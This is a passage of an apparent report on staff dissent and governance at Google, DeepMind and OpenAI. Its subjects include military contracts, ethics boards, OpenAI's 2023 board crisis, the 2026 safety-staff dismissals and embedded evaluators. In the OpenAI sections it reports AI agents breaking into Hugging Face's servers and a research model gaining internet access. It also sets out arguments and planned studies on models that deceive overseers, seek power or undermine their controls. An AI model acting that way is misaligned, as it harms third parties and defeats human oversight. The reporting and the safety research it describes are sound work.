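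The researcher may also want to stay at the company but refuse this one project. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but automated research is lawful and the company has chosen to pursue it. A technician in a federally funded health laboratory has a stronger formal right, because they can refuse research that violates their moral convictions.

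## Google and DeepMind: military work, ethics boards and ethics researchers

Google's code of conduct gives employees a way to report breaches, but no procedure for objecting to what the company builds or for whom. Staff who object have relied on petitions, resignations and access to senior people, and more recently on trade unions. In 2018, petitions and resignations led Google to give up a military contract and promise not to build weapons.

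### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software to pick out objects in the footage. Most Google employees learned of the work in early 2018, and executives assured them that the software only flagged images for a person to check. This did not address the protesters' objection, which was to the project's goal. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter excerpted in the Software Ethics Casebook. They wanted Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

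Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). One of those who resigned said they had grown less and less impressed with how managers treated people's concerns. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract (Common Dreams, 2018). The Intercept (2018) learned that the work would still go on until the contract ended in March 2019, and that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

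A week later Google published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that Google would still do everything it could for the military within these limits. Pichai mentioned cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The signatories had wanted Google out of warfare altogether, and much of warfare involves neither weapons nor surveillance. CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Pichai had not explained how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

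At first, the pledge led Google to give up potential business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles.

The Maven case does well on most of the six tests, although the arrangement was informal. Employees could contest the goal, and anyone on the internal mailing lists could join in. No signatory is known to have lost a job over the letter. Executives answered at staff meetings, and outsiders could follow the dispute in the press. The staff had no vote, but Google badly wanted to keep its engineers and could afford to lose the contract, which it had told them was worth only about $9 million. Google changed its goal, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

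### The nine-day advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition. It had eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions, but they could not block anything.

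Two appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which reminded people of Maven. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had opposed extending legal protections to transgender people. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met, saying it could not function as the company had wanted.

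Google had wanted the council to include a range of political opinion, a reasonable aim for a body advising on technology that everybody uses. The petitioners replied that Google had given a seat to someone who disputed the rights of transgender people, who were among those biased AI was likely to harm. Neither argument refutes the other. But Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research also contained people with irreconcilable views, and it still produced a report that shaped the law. Its members had a definite question to answer, a government waiting for the answer, and the right to publish a dissent. Google's council had a vague subject and no decision to influence, so staff who disliked one of its members had little to lose by forcing it to close.

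The council would have been weak on standing and power even if it had survived. No employee had a seat or a say in choosing the members, and no manager had to act on its advice. The petition showed that Google staff could still stop a company initiative in 2019, but it did not create a better body, and Google did not replace the council with another public one. Letting employees nominate some members might have made the other members easier to accept, though it would also have given the most organised employees considerable influence over which opinions the council heard.

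### The Ethical AI team

Google also employed critics. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, which studied how AI systems could harm people. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about large language models, which learn to predict text from large amounts of writing. The paper warned that these models consumed a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from data too large for anyone to check, and produced fluent text that readers could easily mistake for understanding. It also argued that the race to build larger models was drawing effort away from other approaches, and recommended weighing the costs before building them and exploring alternatives.

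Much of this was a conduct challenge, since a company can document its data and use cleaner electricity. But the question of whether to keep building bigger models concerned one of Google's main lines of research, and Google already used language models in its search engine.

In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru and Google disagree about what happened next.

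Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. The reviewers thought it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told who had been consulted, and said that if they weren't met she would leave on a date to be agreed. Google accepted this as a resignation.

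Gebru said she had never resigned. She had offered to remove her name if managers explained their objections and agreed on a better process, and to discuss a leaving date if they refused. While she was on holiday, a vice-president wrote that her employment was ending immediately, citing an email in which she had told colleagues that their work on diversity documents was pointless. Members of her team added that papers often went through internal review at short notice.

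Any reviewer might make Dean's complaint about missing research, but it is normally a reason to revise a paper, and the conference's own reviewers accepted this one. Even on Google's account, the company ended Gebru's employment before the date she had proposed to negotiate, so "removal" describes the outcome better than "exit". It is less clear that the paper alone caused her removal, because her ultimatum and email would have angered many employers and Google never published its internal inquiry.

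More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. The Ethical AI team asked for an apology, a new and more senior post for Gebru, a different reporting line and a public commitment to academic freedom. In February 2021 Google put the team under another executive, Marian Croak, which roughly met the reporting request, but it did not offer Gebru a job. Dean apologised for how the company had handled the departure and promised clearer rules for reviewing research and more attention to diversity in executives' performance reviews.

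Google dismissed Mitchell on the day Dean announced these changes. She had used a program to search her emails for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru, and Google said she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. Most companies would treat that as a serious breach. Her dismissal meant the team had lost both its leaders within three months.

The team had salaries, inside knowledge and considerable freedom until its work conflicted with something the company was determined to do. Gebru could publish the paper in March 2021 because Google no longer employed her, and Mitchell was listed on it under the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The genome project's grantees had been safer because they held university posts. Google later said it would double its AI ethics staff, but it also kept building larger models. A team inside the company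 can evidently improve how a model is made, but this episode gives little reason to expect the team to survive openly arguing that the company should make something else.

### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use the lab's technology for military purposes, and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never disclosed the board's members or decisions. Journalists later described a single meeting, held at Elon Musk's company SpaceX in 2015. A few months afterwards, Musk helped to found a competitor, OpenAI, and the board does not seem to have met again.

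The founders then spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A committee made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

The original board plainly failed the sixth test, because outsiders could not tell whether it was active or had stopped meeting. That also makes it impossible to judge the board on the other five. The bid for independence was more ambitious than any petition, since it might have taken the power to choose goals away from Google. But the founders had already sold the company, so they needed Google's agreement.

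Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has since concluded that such a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that it is better to have mutual trust and a seat at the table. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes and disputes this remark in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner argues that an executive faces the same pressure with worse incentives, because he has shares in the company and friends among its leaders, and staff cannot see what he argued for. Hassabis is right that a board can be useless, as his own was, but that is a better reason to make a board's decisions visible than to rely on one person's private influence.

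### How long the 2018 victory lasted

The weapons pledge formally lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and a colleague announced new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. Google would instead judge whether the benefits of a use substantially outweighed its risks. Turner objects that a promise to decide later is not a principle. He has a point, since people adopt fixed rules because they expect to be tempted to break them. Google could fairly say that circumstances had changed since 2018, but it gave staff no formal chance to contest the new principles.

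In practice Google had been returning to military customers for years. In 2021 it won a share of Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2022 a share of a Pentagon cloud contract. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees asked their leaders to drop military customers. In April of that year Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins over Nimbus. Protesting had become riskier for employees than it was during Maven, though occupying an office is also more disruptive than signing a letter.

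In March 2026, after the pledge had ended, the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven in 2018 and might do so again. By then the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk.

### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

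Turner spent about two months trying to stop Google from accepting the same terms. Around 250 colleagues signed his petition to Dean, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body that would advise on military deals. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days, and if executives overruled it, the company's AI staff would learn of the decision in a yearly report. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy people evaluate the proposal. They sent him to their subordinates, who told him to expect no answer for months, and he never received an assessment.

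More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. They called refusal "the only way to guarantee that Google does not become associated with such harms" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Google still signed the agreement at the end of April.

Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and one added that Google must remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use. In a memo, management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military, but did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about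 the deal. This secrecy weakened other forms of protest, because employees could not contest a deal they had not heard of.

Turner gives only his own account, and he leaves out what Dean said to him over lunch. Because the contract contains no binding limits, he infers that Dean never threatened to leave. But Turner concedes that the Pentagon might have rejected such limits whatever Dean did. He also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so the company can apparently still refuse work that is obviously for weapons. It is much harder to review an agreement that lets the customer choose the use later and keep it secret.

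Staff gathered 4,000 signatures in 2018 and succeeded, while a later effort that gathered 600, then about 1,000, did not, partly because fewer people signed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise, and that layoffs had made workers easier to ignore. Competition also mattered. The Pentagon reached agreements with Google and six other companies, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). It had also just shown what it might do to a company that refused, whereas in 2018 Google had mainly risked losing a contract.

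### Resignations and a lifelong gag

Turner left, as did René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. Collins (2026) reported Mayrhofer's departure in June in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Dean left in August to start a company, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but nothing public connects his decision with the Pentagon. Two more researchers resigned in October for different reasons. Andreas Kirsch thought Google's oversight too weak for military and classified work, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), so better oversight might have satisfied him.

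Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned over both the military contracts and the technology itself. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm, and that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "will definitely be a net evil". Her letter is the plainest challenge to the purpose of AI research in Google's recent history, but she made it as she was leaving.

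Liguori also revealed that her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Google told the BBC that employees have "dedicated channels" for raising concerns safely. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that in November, after researchers challenged the clause, Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the terms for new ones. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by December Google was also considering amending the older contracts. Liguori gained employees real protection by breaking the rule, because even an unenforced clause can frighten people who don't know it is unenforced.

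### The union

About 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU) in 2025, after the pledge disappeared. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the CWU's members at the office, which employs more than 1,000 people in total, backed a bid for union recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The organisers wanted Google to end military use of its AI by Israel and the United States. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right of moral refusal (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*).

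Google declined to voluntarily recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), its spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Those are the only subjects British law obliges an employer to bargain over when a union wins recognition against the employer's wishes. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that a ballot of about 1,200 staff was approaching and that management was relying on this limit to keep contracts and technologies out of the talks. The union could therefore win the vote and still have no right to discuss the concerns that led most of its organisers to join.

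On the other tests, a recognised union would be a clear improvement. Junior staff would have standing, the law protects members from dismissal for belonging, and management would have to negotiate with the union. The union could also threaten to strike. British law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as their own terms of employment, so a strike for the right to refuse military projects would probably have a stronger claim to protection than one to make Google cancel a contract.

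A right of refusal could change the goal only if Google struggled to replace the people who used it. The organisers told Steinhorn that they have scarce skills and that the company fears losing them. A colleague who spoke to the BBC was less hopeful and said that plenty of people early in their careers would take the jobs.

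## OpenAI: the board, the safety teams and the 2026 dismissals

The organisers at DeepMind want an independent body that could turn down work their employer wants to do. OpenAI has had something similar from the beginning. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and when they added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control of the new company.

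In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also made an unusual promise about its goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It worried that the final stage would become a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

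An employee could use this promise to argue that OpenAI should drop its own programme and assist a more careful competitor. But the promise concerns who should build AGI, so it doesn't help someone who thinks nobody should. OpenAI also did not name anyone to judge whether a rival was safer or nearly finished, or explain how staff could ask for a ruling. The company has never publicly acted on the promise. Its safety rules of April 2025 even allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided it first announced the change and satisfied itself that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

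### The board removes Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November 2023. Three of its six members worked for the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside members were the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Sutskever led the push against Altman, according to Fortune (2024). The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

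Most of the staff took Altman's side. More than 730 threatened to join a new research team at Microsoft unless the board brought back Altman and Brockman (Catacora, 2023, *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI*). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and Fortune (2023) judged that the threat of losing so much talent decided the outcome. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in removing Altman. Altman returned after five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

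The question of purpose came up during those five days. According to the *New York Times*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied that letting it die would be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since OpenAI's charter put its duty to humanity first. But the removal was mainly a challenge to Altman's conduct. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused their decision. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

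The board had more formal power than almost any other body that has challenged an AI company, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. It still lost, because it could not run a research laboratory without researchers. Hirschman thought that exit often weakens voice, but here the threat of a mass exit made the employees' voice almost impossible to resist. Loyalty was probably not their only motive, because the crisis had endangered a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich.

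This is weak evidence about what a board could achieve with a stronger case. If the directors had shown employees evidence that a particular model was dangerous, many might have stayed on the board's side. The board would still have had to consider whether the rest would go to Microsoft and build the same model there.

### Teams that came and went

In July 2023, a few months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received that share. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that Leike wrote as he left that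 safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

Leike objected to OpenAI's conduct rather than its goal of building superintelligence, since his team existed to make superintelligence safe enough to build. Even so, the team had no way to enforce OpenAI's public promise to give it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI had not said how it would calculate that share or who would check it.

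That same month, Vox revealed that so few former employees had criticised OpenAI because the company had asked people who left to sign agreements never to disparage it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI then released most former staff from the agreements and promised not to take anyone's earned shares.

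Besides hurting a few critics financially, the agreements paid people not to explain why they had resigned. A resignation is already ambiguous, as Lowenstein's restaurant shows, and without an explanation the board, the press and the remaining staff could not tell whether a researcher had left because of the company's goal, its conduct or a better offer elsewhere.

In September 2024, OpenAI set up another team, Mission Alignment, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Joshua Achiam led it. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its six or seven members to other work and made Achiam chief futurist. The company called this a routine reorganisation. Unlike Superalignment, the team dealt with OpenAI's purpose, but it was set up to explain that purpose rather than to let people contest it.

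Twelve former employees instead went to court to oppose OpenAI's proposal to end its nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI considered that control an obstacle to raising money. In April 2025 the former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, accusing it of betraying the mission that had attracted them, according to Fortune (2025). Like the signatories of the Bethesda Declaration, they were defending the official goal. OpenAI announced the following month that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the charity's assets and had been negotiating with the company, probably influenced that decision more than the brief did.

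### Who could stop what in late 2026

The reorganisation finished in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about a quarter of the company's shares and kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at that point, so the board was largely supervised by its own members. Three other bodies have some responsibility for safety or the mission.

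| Body | Who sits on it | Who appoints them | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Altman and outside directors, joined by Paul Christiano in September 2026 | The board itself | Almost anything, by replacing the company's directors |
| Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors, including Zico Kolter (chair) and Christiano | The Foundation board | The release of a model |
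| Safety Advisory Group | Senior safety staff, whom the company's safety rules do not name | The company's leaders | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations |
| Mission Advisory Council | Not publicly clear | Not publicly clear | Not publicly clear |

The Safety and Security Committee is the most important of these to a critic. Its chair, Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the attorneys general required that he stay off the company's own board. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release even when a model has met the company's risk thresholds. An engineer who opposes releasing a model despite flawless test results could therefore, in principle, try to persuade the committee, but has no right to a hearing. Under the company's reporting policy, Compliance staff decide whether a concern reaches the committee.

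In late 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire its own staff, but thought the commitments might turn out to be "just the words on paper" (Fortune, 2025). Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's safety incidents by September 2026, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article.

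A power over releases also comes late for researchers who object to automated AI research, because they worry about models that the company may use internally for months before releasing them, if it ever does. OpenAI has begun to add earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says the company should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its behaviour). OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also says that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to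 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It is not clear whether the committee asked for that pause.

These are serious checks on conduct. But an argument that the company should never train such a model has no obvious place in a safety case, because a safety case has to show how to do the training safely.

The Safety Advisory Group works at an earlier stage than the committee. Under the April 2025 version of the company's safety rules, it reviews evidence about a model's safeguards and dangerous abilities and advises the chief executive or a deputy, who decides. OpenAI first applied that version to a release in its report on o3 and o4-mini. The group's members probably know more about the models than Kolter's committee does, but the company's leaders choose them and can overrule them. Judging by its name, the Mission Advisory Council might consider the goal itself,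 but there is little public information about what it does.

### Why Paul Christiano joined the board

Christiano is an unusual director because he thinks the industry may cause a catastrophe. At OpenAI, he helped develop a key method of training language models. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre on keeping AI under human control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, September 2026), he estimated a 4 per cent risk of permanently losing control of AI within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He presented these figures as rough statements of belief, not the results of a model.

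He argues that companies may soon automate AI research completely, and that the improved systems could then speed up their own improvement until they far surpass people. He also argues that developers train their systems to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the systems to deceive their overseers and seek power. He believes that if anyone builds superintelligence without better ways to align it, people will lose control for good and most of them could die. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

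Christiano's stated reason for joining OpenAI was that the company could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He argued that developers could improve safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about dangers even before governments agreed on common rules. He said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and he asked people to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

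Like the mirror-life scientists, he challenges the goal conditionally, but his condition is better alignment rather than evidence of harmlessness. He has much better standing than they had, since he sits on the committee that can block a release. The risk is that his presence will reassure outsiders even though they can't tell whether anyone listens to him, because the committee's work is confidential. George Ball's colleagues in the Johnson administration grew comfortable with his dissent in much the same way.

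### Brockman's donations and the company's politics

Staff had more visible success with the company's politics. In 2025 Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the fund campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or of new data centres. The fund expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026.

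Brockman described the gift as personal. Some employees openly said they saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, reports that on 1 June 2026 Kwon showed staff a draft of a blog post about OpenAI's political views. In the published post, the company said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance. Brockman's message became public only at the end of September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

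Nobody used a formal procedure, and Brockman was under no obligation to reply. The staff had influence because they were hard to replace. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies had offered the most sought-after researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep such people. Staff told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

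The evidence that staff changed Brockman's mind is good, because his message linked the decision to the effect on his colleagues. The evidence that they changed OpenAI's position on the bills is weaker. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed its policy positions to what the company was seeing in its technology, and Curi's sources point out that executives had their own reason to adapt, since some regulation had come to look inevitable. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

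These campaigns were about how society should govern AI research, not whether OpenAI should do it. OpenAI also lost fairly little by giving way, since it kept building its models and Leading the Future had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The three dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who studied whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, and Jasmine Wang, who co-led the work on safety cases. That July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had asked METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

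OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the company added on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three in a statement to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It did not connect the dismissals with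 METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and denied the accusations one by one.

Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with the evaluator METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its rules during the work, and he tried to follow them as they stood. OpenAI maintains that the policies were clear.

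Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his own managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI has not said publicly which documents it thinks he mishandled. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

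Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She agreed that she had, but said the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

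The letter also addressed two rumours. The first was that the three had leaked the details in a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. All three denied this and argued that the article had harmed their own negotiations with other companies. The second was that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They said nobody had ever raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond.

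Either side could be right on much of this. An employer may have good reasons to keep details of a personnel investigation private, and safety researchers can break security rules like anyone else. OpenAI holds nearly all of the evidence and has released none of it, but some of the claims would be easy to check with access to it. Wang's requests to the IT department and Balesni's exchanges with his managers should have left records. Checking Korbak's case would mean comparing his messages with the rules in force when he sent them.

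All three cases ended in removal, whatever the motive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still gave the same two accounts on 23 October, and no independent finding appears to have become public since. It is also not publicly known who conducted the investigation, whether the Safety and Security Committee approved the dismissals, or whether any of the three bodies answered the letter.

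Legal protection would be uncertain even if the researchers are right. California's new law probably does not protect disclosures to an evaluator hired by the company, and the researchers describe their contacts with outsiders as ordinary work, not whistleblowing.

### What the letter asked for

The three wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and none of them objected to it. Most of their requests were about how the company behaved. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors into the company, to set clear rules for staff who work with those assessors, and to reaffirm that employees could raise concerns.

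Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people or other software can read it for signs of deception. Models with a different design might reason in a form that nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues therefore went further and asked frontier companies to stop pursuing developments that make monitoring harder while safety depends on it. This challenges the purpose of one line of research, but only conditionally, because a reliable substitute for reading the model's reasoning would remove the objection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly expressed a similar worry about a race towards models that nobody can monitor, so the idea was not radical inside the company.

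The other concern in the letter was that the dismissals would frighten the people who remained. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. A company cannot remove that fear by saying the dismissals had nothing to do with safety unless it also explains the reasons for them. Colleagues who cannot tell which ordinary habit was treated as misconduct will sensibly avoid several that might have been.

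### Assessors inside the company

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but it did not. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems and their risks. Balesni had helped to found Apollo.

The agreements are narrower than Altman's 12 September pledge to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies. They also wanted evaluators to be free to report disagreements with each other or with a company's employees, which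 would allow something like a minority report.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the team's questions: whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

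NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its White House accord commitments and did not mention Altman's pledge. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also has the right to disclose the limits it worked under, which should help readers judge how much to trust a reassuring report.

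The protocols contain sections on settling disputes and on conversations between assessors and employees. These sections may give employees some of the clarity that Korbak and his colleagues asked for, at least when employees talk to the four chosen groups. The sections would not obviously help someone who, like Balesni, was negotiating with other companies.

The stated scope covers the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring, but not the company's goals. An assessor's findings could still be relevant to those goals. If Apollo reported next spring that training rewards models for undermining their overseers, and that nobody knows how to prevent it, that would be strong evidence for stopping that kind of training. A clinical trial's data monitoring board has a formal role in recommending a halt, but the published terms don't give Apollo one. The decision would therefore rest with OpenAI's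 leaders and, if they wanted to release the model, Kolter's committee.

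## Anthropic: a safety-focused company and the staff who doubt its course

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has presented itself ever since as the more safety-minded of the leading developers, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes. The founders thought powerful AI could be extremely dangerous but believed it was coming whatever they did, so they argued that it was better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave the lead to people who care less about safety. A company at the front can study the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable and advise governments from experience.

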